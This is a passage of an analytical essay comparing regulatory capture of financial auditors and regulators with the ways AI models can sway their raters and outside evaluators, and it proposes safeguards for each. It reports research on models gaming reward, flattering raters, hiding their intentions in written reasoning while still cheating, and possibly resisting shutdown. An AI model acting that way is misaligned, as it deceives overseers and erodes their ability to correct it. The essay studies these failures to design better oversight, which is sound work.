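A regulator's decision affects a company only through the people who run it, who may obey, appeal, or pay the fine and carry on. A rating used in training changes an AI system directly, without a decision to comply. This makes both good and bad corrections more effective. An auditor who wrongly accepts one client's accounts misleads that company's investors, but raters who consistently reward a misleading style train the model to use it with everyone.

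The system also writes the material that the rater judges. A financial auditor can count the stock in a warehouse or ask a bank to confirm a balance, but a rater comparing two summaries of a long document may have time to read only the summaries. This difference is one of degree, since the Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about MCAS, and some raters can run code or look up a source.

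Companies have always known more than regulators about their own costs and products, but an AI system may also be better than its rater at the skills that judging requires, such as following a long argument or noticing a subtle error. Rauba and colleagues add that checking becomes pointless once it takes longer than doing the task. In January 2026 they reported that models could complete tasks that take people about five hours, up from about half an hour a year earlier, and newer models can handle longer ones. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers using other AI systems as monitors but warns that they could fail in the same ways and that people might trust them too much.

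Speed and scale add to the difficulty. A company that wants to win over 100 inspectors must approach each of them, and any of them might report it. A model with a habit of flattery can flatter all its raters without extra effort. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents could make huge numbers of rapid decisions that are harmless individually but seriously damaging together. Uniformity does help testers, who can look for a common habit in any copy of the model.

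### Punishment

Managers fear fines, prison and disgrace. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so these penalties may not deter them. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most agents that received a sanction committed another crime, typically within an hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. The result therefore shows mainly that a sanction may fail when it leaves an agent's instructions unchanged, and it is weak evidence of how agents with ordinary instructions would respond.

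Punishment also requires a target that will not escape it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that people cannot easily shed their bodies and social ties to avoid a penalty, while AI agents have no such "identity friction". It suggests penalties that would hinder an agent's work, such as losing network access or having to pay for computing power. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run. These corporations could own property and be sued. Their AI managers would need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the threat of losing them should encourage the managers to obey the law.

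This proposal would make AI systems more like firms, and might give them the same problems. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down or hide its defects. Kolt similarly warns that an agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else, the same conflict that auditors already have.

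The weakness of punishment against AI systems matters more after training than during it, because training on a low rating changes a model even if the prospect of that rating does not deter it. The law can still punish the developer.

### People who object

A company needs its employees' cooperation, and some refuse. Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chairman, and a KPMG partner reported the leak of inspection lists. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that executives may avoid a crime that would benefit their company because they personally face the legal risk, while most of the gain goes to others.

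These restraints are weaker than they sound. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* observes that companies pay executives and board members in stock options, so the people who are supposed to restrain a company have a stake in what it is maximizing. Enron also had Carl Bass removed for objecting.

Similarly, in Shen and colleagues' experiment, some agents raised ethical concerns by e-mail, but the others ignored them and then left them out of later messages, so the teams lost the benefit of their dissent. With a newer model, the teams' ethical disadvantage in the consulting tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the same 0-to-1 scale, and it nearly disappeared in a task about treating hospital patients. In the other programming task, recommending news articles, the gap stayed at 0.14. Better training can therefore replace some of the restraint that human colleagues provide, but not reliably.

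AI companies still employ people who can object to how a model behaves, but that may change as AI takes over more of their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments may likewise become less responsive to people once they no longer need people to do their work.

### A developer is not an ideal legislature

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants the truth about the firm and will pay the agency to report it. An AI developer, by contrast, may profit from a flattering score, because approval and a high leaderboard rank attract users and customers.

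Imagine a developer that would lose 4% of its subscribers if it removed a flattering habit from its AI system. If it kept the habit, it would have a one in ten chance of a scandal that would lose it 20%, an expected loss of 2%. A developer that cared only about subscriptions would keep the habit, even if perfectly independent raters had told it the truth. Competition could strengthen this incentive if users moved to more flattering products, or weaken it if they moved to more accurate ones.

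A developer is therefore closer to Enron's managers, who benefited from the inflated profits, than to the investors who needed accurate accounts. Unlike those managers, the developer may also need to know how competent its model is, because a model that only looks competent will fail customers who depend on its work.

### Does the argument prove too much about corporations?

Comparing AI systems to companies can give reasons for reassurance as well as concern. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applies the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they have abilities and resources far beyond any individual's, so by the same reasoning they should eventually take control of the future from humanity. Corporations do cause harm, but people do not generally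 regard them as a threat to human survival, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, or are not clever or coherent enough to take over. If that is what makes them safe, Grace says, the argument about AI should mention it and show that AI is different. (Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.)

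Two researchers who replied to the essay tried to supply the missing step by arguing that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. They reasoned that each corporation contains relatively few people, who have only partly shared aims and trouble coordinating, while developers can keep making AI systems more capable without facing those limits. Arbital makes a similar point. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because thousands of people can share the work. But a company that entered a Go tournament in 2010 could have done little better than send its strongest player. Hiring more people doesn't make anyone think faster, while an AI system might run faster and work with copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

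This answers Grace's challenge, but it relies on predictions about how capable AI systems will become and how well copies of them will cooperate. Shen and colleagues' teams, whose members all ran on the same model, still had trouble coordinating. Comparing AI systems only with corporations is also selective. Governments are more powerful, and some have built nuclear arsenals and caused enormous disasters, so large human organizations as a whole have a less reassuring record than companies alone.

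Capturing an overseer takes much less power than causing a catastrophe. Railroads influenced the Interstate Commerce Commission without threatening human survival, and a chatbot could make its raters less reliable without being able to take over anything. Grace's argument is therefore a reason not to infer catastrophe from capture, but it is not evidence that capture won't happen. Arbital also warns against the opposite mistake of inferring that society would survive a superintelligence because it has survived corporations.

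### Does economics predict trouble from cleverer agents?

Laffont and Tirole's model belongs to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about delegated work. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used this theory to criticize Christiano's "What failure looks like", in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies until people lose influence over the future.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson notes that economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but have not found that cleverer agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in these models are usually modest. Hanson doubts that a rich twelve-year-old choosing someone to manage the family fortune would do better with a less capable manager.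 Anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

Two other researchers examined the theory and consulted specialists in it. They replied that it says little either way about this kind of AI risk, for several reasons:

- Despite an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.
- Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. This rules out a harmful action that nobody had thought of, which is what many people fear from AI.
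- The results depend heavily on the details of each model, so they may not apply to a new situation.
- Most models assume that courts will enforce the contract, which may not hold against a sufficiently powerful AI.

The first two points seriously weaken Hanson's inference. If every agent in a model is perfectly rational, the model cannot compare clever agents with less clever ones, so the lack of a result about cleverness is not evidence that cleverness is harmless. Hanson replied that one can object to the assumptions of any theory, and that the original claim concerned only who should bear the burden of proof. That is fair, but the literature has hardly studied the case, so it cannot place much of a burden on either side.

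Christiano told the two researchers that the scenario does not require unusually large losses from delegation. Suppose a fortune grows by 10% a year, and a manager takes 5% of the owner's share each year and invests it at the same rate. The owner gets richer every year, but after 14 years the manager has more than the owner. Principal-agent models estimate how much the manager can take but don't predict how the manager will use it.

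The case of Edward V of England is a darker version of Hanson's example. Edward became king at twelve in 1483, and within months his appointed protector deposed him and took the throne as Richard III. Critics have listed similar cases, but these don't show that a large gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, because adult rulers have often lost power to their advisers too. Testing that would require comparing how often child and adult rulers were betrayed. Edward's case does show that Hanson's modest losses depend on institutions strong enough to punish a dishonest agent.

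Newer work has not settled the dispute. Rauba and colleagues argue that economists' concepts fit AI well. They classify an agent that misbehaves where its supervisor cannot see as a case of "moral hazard", and one that behaves well only to win trust as "adverse selection". They answer the objection that real agents are not perfectly rational by arguing that developers explicitly train AI systems to optimize, so the assumption of rationality may suit these systems better than it suits people. But they concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with a language model would be.

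Kolt is more doubtful, because many AI failures come from incompetence, which better incentives would not fix. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) partly reconciles these views by noting that conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. An agent that shares the principal's aims can still do the wrong thing if the two have different information. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats whether an AI agent responds to incentives as something to measure, since a contract gives the agent an incentive only if its behaviour can respond to the contract.

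*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) drops the usual assumption that both sides understand the world equally well, but makes the agent the one who is mistaken. The worry about AI is that the people overseeing the system will be the mistaken ones, so the gap in the theory remains.

Experimental evidence is more direct but mixed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's finding that more capable agents often exploited mistakes in their reward, earning a higher proxy score but a lower true one. Greater capability can therefore do harm, at least when the reward is wrong. But the newer model in Shen and colleagues' study behaved better in teams, so developers can improve conduct along with ability.

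### Which inferences survive

The evidence from firms shows that expert overseers with legal powers can lose their independence even when nobody bribes them or plans it, so developers should not assume that raters will stay independent by default. But only studies of AI can show whether AI systems change their raters' standards.

Some of the mechanisms also apply to AI systems. An AI system can control what its rater sees, drive away users who would object, or gradually make a doubtful practice seem normal, and none of these requires money. But raters do not hope for a future job or a renewed contract from the model, as regulators and auditors might from a firm.

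Frequencies observed in firms apply much less well to AI systems. The rate of false reports in Gujarat cannot predict how often raters will be wrong, because the plants there chose and underpaid their auditors, while an AI system neither chooses nor underpays its raters. Severity is just as uncertain, because copying can spread a fault to millions of users, while retraining can remove it from every copy at once. The figures from firms are more useful for judging how an AI company might influence the evaluators it pays.

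## Which safeguards carry over to AI feedback

A language model does not pay its overseers, so safeguards that only remove financial ties between an overseer and a client do little in AI training. But the Gujarat reforms also changed who chose each auditor and made it likely that someone would catch a false reading. Developers can copy both changes, though most of the evidence that they work comes from auditors rather than raters.

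### Choosing and paying raters

Just as auditors can be assigned at random, each answer can be sent to a randomly chosen rater whom neither the model nor its developers picked. This works only if the model cannot tell who will judge it. Thumbs-up buttons fail that condition, because users decide whether to click and reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In Williams and colleagues' study, a chatbot therapist learned to encourage harmful plans only when talking to the few users who would approve. A developer could keep the buttons but also send paid raters a random sample of all conversations, including those with people who have since stopped using the system. This would help detect a chatbot that drives its critics away, but it would not help with a weakness that all raters share, such as a preference for a confident tone.

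Paying raters the same whether they approve or reject is easy, since the developer sets their pay. But a developer who wants a high score could still keep generous raters and drop strict ones, so someone other than the developer should hire them. Paying for accuracy requires some answers of known quality. If raters were instead paid for agreeing with one another, a rater who spotted a subtle mistake and expected most colleagues to miss it would earn more by approving the answer.

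Bringing in new raters is the counterpart of rotating auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in other fields for lessons about AI. It cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Raters might similarly get used to a model's style. New raters help only if they have not already got used to it elsewhere, for instance by using the same chatbot at home. They also lack experience, so if new and old raters disagree about the same stored answers, the developer needs another way to find out who is right.

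Retraining the reward model can't replace bringing in fresh raters, because new ratings from the same people reflect the same standards. Retraining also has a mixed record of fixing errors in the reward model itself. Wang and colleagues cite work by Wolf and others in which repeated retraining reduced the exploitation of such errors only with certain methods of updating the model and reusing old data.

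### A back-check on raters

Suppose raters judge 10,000 answers, approving 7,000 and rejecting 3,000. Experts then back-check a random sample of 200 approved answers and 100 rejected ones, spending an hour on each answer. They find that 40 of the approved answers are wrong and 10 of the rejected ones are right.

In the sample, the raters were wrong on 20% of approvals and 10% of rejections, so overall they approved about 1,400 wrong answers and rejected about 300 right ones. The number of right answers is therefore about 7,000 − 1,400 + 300 = 5,900. The raters' approval rate of 70% overstates the model's accuracy, which is about 59%. Because the sample is small, the number of wrong answers approved could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 1,800.

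The same figures imply that raters approved 34% of about 4,100 wrong answers. A developer can compare this share across types of answer and track it over time. If raters approve 50% of wrong answers that flatter the user but 25% of other wrong answers, training will favour flattery, and collecting more ratings will not correct this. In the small model of partial capture, a captured corrector's own records looked normal, and only an outside measurement like this one exposed the problem.

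The checks in this example take 300 hours of expert time. They would probably be enough to detect a change if the error rate among approvals rose from 20% to 30%, but not if it rose only to 25%. Measuring the rate twice as precisely takes four times as many checks.

### When nobody can measure the truth

The main obstacle is that a back-check requires a correct answer that someone can measure. Gujarat's back-checkers could put an instrument in a chimney, but no instrument measures whether a chatbot gave good advice about a family quarrel. Experts may disagree about such advice, and a persuasive answer may sway them too. In other cases, such as a long research report, a right answer exists, but checking it would take more time than anyone has.

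Developers can get around part of this problem by planting a mistake in an answer they know to be sound and seeing whether raters notice. Wang and colleagues describe a related technique, Evaluator Stress Tests, which compares how a reward model responds to changes in an answer's formatting and to damage to its meaning. A score that depends more on the formatting is a warning. However, raters may find planted mistakes easier to spot than those a trained model makes, because training favours mistakes that raters miss.

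AI judges cannot replace expert checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the amount of verified data needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 expert checks without an AI judge therefore needs at least 500 with such a judge.

### Separating the builders from the graders

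Companies can have one team build a model and another grade it, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act stops auditors from designing the financial systems they audit. The grading team needs a manager who does not depend on the launch, and its tests must stay out of training.

Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and others that shows why the second condition matters. Reading a model's written reasoning exposed cheating on programming tasks better than watching its actions alone. But when the researchers used this monitoring in training, models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, and they kept cheating. A test can therefore stop working when developers train on its results, even if a separate team runs it. KPMG's use of leaked inspection lists undermined inspections in a similar way, because the inspectors saw files that the firm had already improved.

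### Optimizing less where raters are easily swayed

Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress should weaken a firm's incentives when the firm can influence the agency supervising it. The counterpart in AI is to optimize less strongly on topics where back-checks show that raters are easily misled.

Developers already have a way to limit how far feedback moves a model. The usual training method maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting version. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering and raters' weakness for flattery gives those answers one extra point of reward. Training then raises the share of flattering answers to about 15% with β at 2, 23% with β at 1 and 45% with β at 0.5.

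A large β would equally hold back answers that earned their extra point by being more accurate. A large β therefore makes sense for emotional advice, where raters may be easy to please, and a small one for code that automatic tests can check. Even then, the penalty measures only how far a model has moved, not whether it has moved in a bad direction. Wang and colleagues report severe exploitation of reward models under strict limits of this kind, and note that a model can adopt a sycophantic tone while barely increasing the penalty.

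### AI judges and their shared errors

An AI judge may favour work like its own, even though it does not get tired and has no prospect of a job with the developer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models scored their own output higher than other text that human annotators considered equally good.

A model that judges its own answers can favor them from the start, without anyone having captured it, because the same preferences shape both its answers and its judgments. Training on those judgments would still reinforce the preferences.

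Judges can also favour models other than themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves. When a judge would have given the same wrong answer as the model, it marked that answer correct. The researchers recommend checking each pair of judge and model against verified answers, because a judge's general accuracy does not show how it will rate a particular model.

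A panel of judges from different companies seems a natural remedy, so Kohli tested one. Nine AI models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

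n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c),

where k is the number of judges and c is the correlation. Nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all miss fewer than one. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

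Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority views. But the panel was worth only about two independent votes on three sets of sentences and on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers. Human annotators also made correlated errors, though fewer, and were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentences.

Changing the type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, literal reading of the instructions, unwritten conventions, or disagreement among the human raters.

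An example with invented numbers shows how shared errors limit a panel. Suppose each judge misses 10% of faults, and half of those misses come from a blind spot that all the judges share. Adding a second judge reduces the share of faults they all miss to about 5.3%, but no number of extra judges can bring it below 5%. If their errors were fully independent, two judges would together miss only 1%. Adding one judge with different weaknesses can therefore catch more faults than adding any number of similar ones.

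### Updating the evaluator along with the model

If a model learns to exploit its evaluator, developers can keep improving the evaluator as they train the model. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tested this idea on AI agents that write code, scientific papers and mathematical proofs. Their system repeatedly edits the agents' code and keeps the versions that score best. It works in stages:

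1. One evaluator grades all the work and does not change during the stage.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them against decisions that people or automatic tests have already made.
3. At the end of the stage, a rival takes over only if it does better on that fixed set of decisions.
4. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator.

The fixed set limits how far the evaluator can drift. If every evaluator's measured accuracy is within two percentage points of its true accuracy on the full set, a new evaluator can be at most four points less accurate than the one it replaces. This limit applies only to decisions like those in the set, and the agents may learn to produce work unlike anything in it.

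In the paper-writing experiment, a reviewer from the comparison system, which never changed its evaluators, accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of AI papers. It still agreed with 80% of the real decisions on the human papers, but it had become too strict, because the real reviewers had accepted half of those papers.

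Equal acceptance rates do not prove equal treatment. No human reviewers assessed the AI papers, so if those papers were worse than the human ones, a reviewer that accepted both at the same rate would still favour AI. Acceptance also depended heavily on the choice of reviewer. Four AI reviewers accepted between 1% and 64% of the papers by one AI writer, so a developer free to choose the reviewer would have plenty of room for evaluator shopping.

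The results for proofs were less encouraging. Iacob and colleagues' best proof-writer averaged 4.33 out of 7 from three AI graders, compared with 4.07 for an existing system designed by people. But one of those graders had developed alongside the proof-writer. Without that grader, the proof-writer averaged 4.03 and the existing system 4.08, so the advantage disappeared.

The best evidence for the method comes from programming, because automatic tests could check the finished work. The agent trained with an evolving reviewer passed 82.1% of new tasks, while the comparison system passed 75.0%. An evolving evaluator can therefore help when something outside the loop can check the results.

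*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) also relies on a fixed reference. Its evaluator reads several answers to the same question and writes yes-or-no criteria to tell them apart. It is rewarded for criteria that divide the answers, and most rewarded when exactly half of them meet a criterion. But "opens with a compliment" could divide the answers as evenly as "reaches the right conclusion", and reversing every yes and no would earn the same reward. The researchers therefore also reward the evaluator for agreeing with their earlier ranking of answers by quality.

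The method outperformed much larger fixed evaluators in tests, and Tencent now uses a model trained with it in WeChat's search service. In trials there, the model increased the number of searches and the time users spent. Those figures measure engagement, so they do not establish that the evaluator had become better at recognizing accurate answers.

### AI companies and their outside evaluators

The old safeguards apply directly to AI companies because these companies can offer money, jobs and access to the people who evaluate them. Raji and colleagues surveyed American auditing systems in fields ranging from organic food to clinical trials. In all six third-party systems that used private auditors, the audited company chose and paid the auditor. In the other four, a regulator did the auditing. They conclude that an audit may be no better than a company's review of itself if the company chooses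 and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope, and faces few consequences.

Some early audits of AI products had these weaknesses. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped decide what questions its auditors would ask. HireVue, another hiring software company, controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. They also suggest an oversight board like the one for financial auditors.

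*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing the companies that build the most advanced systems. Auditors would use confidential information to check how a company manages risk as a whole, as well as how its models behave. The safeguards include waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, limits on consulting, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, which could check an auditor's work by having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access.

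Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. They do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. Many of them work for organizations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more demand for audits, though they also propose limits on such organizations.

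Changing who pays evaluators would still leave them dependent on developers for access. Developers choose whether to let evaluators test unreleased models, so an evaluator may soften a report to avoid losing access to the next model. This can happen even at a non-profit that accepts no money from the company. Mandatory audits with a legal right of access would reduce this pressure.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar dependence in 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access they needed were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires evaluators to be able to run and repeat their tests. It is still a useful warning that inviting outsiders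 to design a test does not give them the power to continue when the host objects.

The shortage of experts limits several safeguards. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. Choosing auditors at random from a handful of organizations would often pick the same one, and a long waiting period for former company employees could exclude many qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks without leading an audit.

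### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor with no financial ties to a company might still use that company's AI model to do the audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- **Control:** An internal team under the same management gets 1, an outside firm paid by the company gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by someone else gets 3.
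- **Shared technology:** An auditor that uses the same AI model and tools as the system under audit gets 0. The highest grade requires no shared AI components, or checks by ordinary software that gives the same result for anyone who runs it.
- **Evidence:** A system's own account of what it did gets 0. Records get higher grades the harder it is for the system, its operator or its supplier to alter or invent them.

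The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 overall if it used the company's own model, because that model could miss the same faults as the system it was auditing.

Taking the lowest grade as the overall grade stops a strength in one area from hiding a serious weakness in another. But a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence may not represent equal protection, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that dividing one scale differently would change the overall grades. They also calculate that an internal team using an AI agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could detect. They assumed the probabilities behind that figure, so it illustrates their model and does not estimate how real audits perform.

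### Illinois, licensed regulators and evaluators inside companies

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result of the audit. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators.

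The Illinois law still lets developers choose and pay their auditors. It forbids the most blatant deals between them, but an auditor whose report displeases a developer could lose that developer's fees in later years. DeAngelo described the same dependence in financial auditing.

The audits may also be narrow. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as covering whether a developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader examination of the models' risks and the measures against them. If Skadden's description is right, a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak safety plan. The developer must publish a high-level summary of each audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

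In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose instead that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Competition among the regulators might produce better ways of testing AI, but it could also reward leniency, as it did among New York's emissions testers. Hadfield and Clark want governments to prevent this by auditing the regulators against the required results. That depends on measuring the results well, which is the same obstacle that back-checks face. Clark works at Anthropic, which could be among the companies choosing a regulator.

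Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also work inside AI companies, with about as much access to information as ordinary employees, or more. Supervisors already work this way inside the largest American banks and nuclear plants. AI systems change so often that an annual audit can be out of date within weeks, while an auditor inside the company can see changes as they happen.

Resident evaluators may come to see the company's problems as its managers do. David Beim's interviewees said this had happened to examiners from the New York Fed. An outside body should therefore pay and promote the evaluators, whereas Boeing paid and promoted the employees who represented the aviation regulator. The outside body could also move evaluators between companies and have some of their assessments repeated by a second team that has no daily contact with the company. If the resident evaluators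 were consistently more lenient than the second team, the outside body would have reason to suspect that they had become too close to the company.

| Safeguard | Between an AI system and its raters | Between an AI company and its outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | In part: users choose whether to rate | Carries over, but there are few qualified evaluators |
| Pay unrelated to approval | Carries over | Carries over, if someone other than the company pays |
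| Back-checks | In part: someone must be able to measure the truth | Carries over, if the second evaluator gets equal access |
| Fresh evaluators | In part: new raters may already know the system | In part: experts are scarce |
| Separating builders and graders | Carries over, if the tests stay out of training | Carries over |
| Weaker optimization | In part: it also slows real improvement | In part: less can depend on any one result |
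| Waiting periods before changing jobs | Does not: a model has no jobs to offer | In part: long waits would exclude many experts |

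## Reform after scandal as a way of correcting captured feedback

Governments seldom adopt safeguards like these until something goes wrong. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed, and Gujarat set up its pollution audits after farmers took the state to court. This suggests a hopeful model in which scandals do the correcting when the usual corrector has failed:

1. An optimizer gradually captures its corrector, and errors build up.
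2. The errors cause a failure that the public can see.
3. The failure reveals the capture.
4. Outsiders step in and make the corrector independent again.

If this model is right, the argument from continual correction survives, though with longer gaps between corrections.

Scandals can be added to the earlier model of partial capture, in which each round of optimization adds 1 to the error and the corrector removes half of the error it recognizes. Suppose a scandal breaks out when the true error reaches 15. If the corrector overlooks 80% of the error, the error settles at 10 and no scandal occurs. If it overlooks 90%, the error climbs from 2, its level under an independent corrector, and passes 15 after 25 rounds. Scandals can therefore end severe capture but leave moderate capture in place.

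Severe capture also does a lot of damage before the scandal, with the error averaging about 9.6 over those 25 rounds. If a reform cuts the error back to 2 but the corrector immediately returns to overlooking 90%, the error climbs again, and its long-run average is hardly better than under moderate capture with no scandals. If the reform keeps the corrector independent for 25 rounds before capture returns, the average falls to about 5.8.

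### Why reform comes in waves

Moore and colleagues, who described moral seduction in auditors, also tried to explain why lawmakers tolerate conflicts of interest for so long. They argue that issues such as auditor independence go through a cycle:

1. An industry wins changes in the law that work to its advantage.
2. It presents them as good for the public, so potential opponents take little notice.
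3. Some firms go too far and inflict losses on people with influence, who fight back.
4. The outrage fades, and the industry resumes its lobbying.

A letter that Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent to SEC chairman Arthur Levitt in 2000 illustrates the second stage. David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron audit, wrote the letter, which called Andersen's double role as auditor and consultant "valuable to the investing public".

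The third stage requires losses that people notice, such as those of employees whose savings were in Enron shares. Investors who would have earned slightly more with better information never find out. Moore and colleagues expect a backlash mainly when an industry causes noticeable losses.

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) describes a similar pattern called the "regulatory sine curve". Scattered investors usually lose to better-organized industries, much as in Stigler's theory. A crisis changes this for a while because ambitious politicians see a reward in organizing investors and pushing a law through. Once the crisis passes, regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators begin to cut it back. Coffee thinks the problem is worst for systemic risk, the danger that one failure will spread through the whole financial system. Even investors'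 usual representatives, such as pension funds and unions, may side with the industry on this issue, because limits on risk can reduce lending and cost jobs.

Coffee (2018) wrote that almost all changes to American financial regulation since 2012 had been toward deregulation. They included weakening the stress tests for banks, which Coffee considered perhaps the most useful part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

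A retreat from a reform does not prove that the industry has recaptured its regulator, since the reform may have been a mistake. Coffee agrees that crisis laws often contain flaws and says that the later part of the cycle usually removes them quickly. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at which rules legislators repeal first. They should start with the rules that have the least evidence behind them if they are fixing mistakes, but with the rules that cost the industry most, however well those rules work, if the industry has regained its influence.

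### Whether crisis laws are badly made

Romano (2005) argues in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that a scandal is a bad time to write a law. The share of Americans who told Gallup they had a lot of confidence in big business fell from 28% in June 2001 to 20% a year later. With elections approaching, Republicans who doubted the Sarbanes-Oxley bill dropped their opposition to avoid seeming to obstruct it. Romano says Congress filled the law with ideas that reformers had been promoting for years, some of which had little to do with Enron. The Senate added, without debate, a ban on company loans to executives.

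Romano compared four of the law's provisions with the available research. Of 25 studies of auditors' consulting work, 15 found no link with audit quality, one found no link at the largest firms, and three found that consulting improved audits. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found no benefit from making every member independent. Congress nevertheless banned much of the consulting and required fully independent committees.

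However, Congress could not have read all of this research before the vote. Thirteen of the 25 studies of consulting are dated 2003 or later, although drafts of some may have circulated earlier. Fee studies like these also cannot detect a bias shared by all auditors who are paid by their clients.

Romano places the 2002 law in a longer pattern. After the First World War, American farm prices collapsed because farmers grew more grain than they could sell, and Congress responded in 1921 by regulating speculators. The historian Stuart Banner, whom Romano cites, found that Britain and the United States passed new securities laws in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries only after stock markets had fallen. But the crash of October 1987, which involved no corporate scandal, produced little new regulation.

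Romano recommends making the four provisions optional and having Congress automatically review any law it passes in an emergency. The review is sensible, but Coffee's theory suggests that one held five years after a scandal would come after the public had stopped paying attention and the industry had recovered its advantage. It would be safer if the law specified in advance what evidence would justify repeal.

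Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the law was unevenly drafted and that Congress did not examine it in the usual way. But Brown says it seems to have improved how companies govern themselves, and that nobody yet had the data to settle whether some provisions cost more than they were worth.

Romano's criticism also leaves out the creation of the PCAOB. The evidence for its inspections is stronger than for anything else in the Act, yet they came out of the same rushed process as the ban on loans. A rushed law can therefore contain both good and bad provisions.

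### Scandals and regulation in 26 countries

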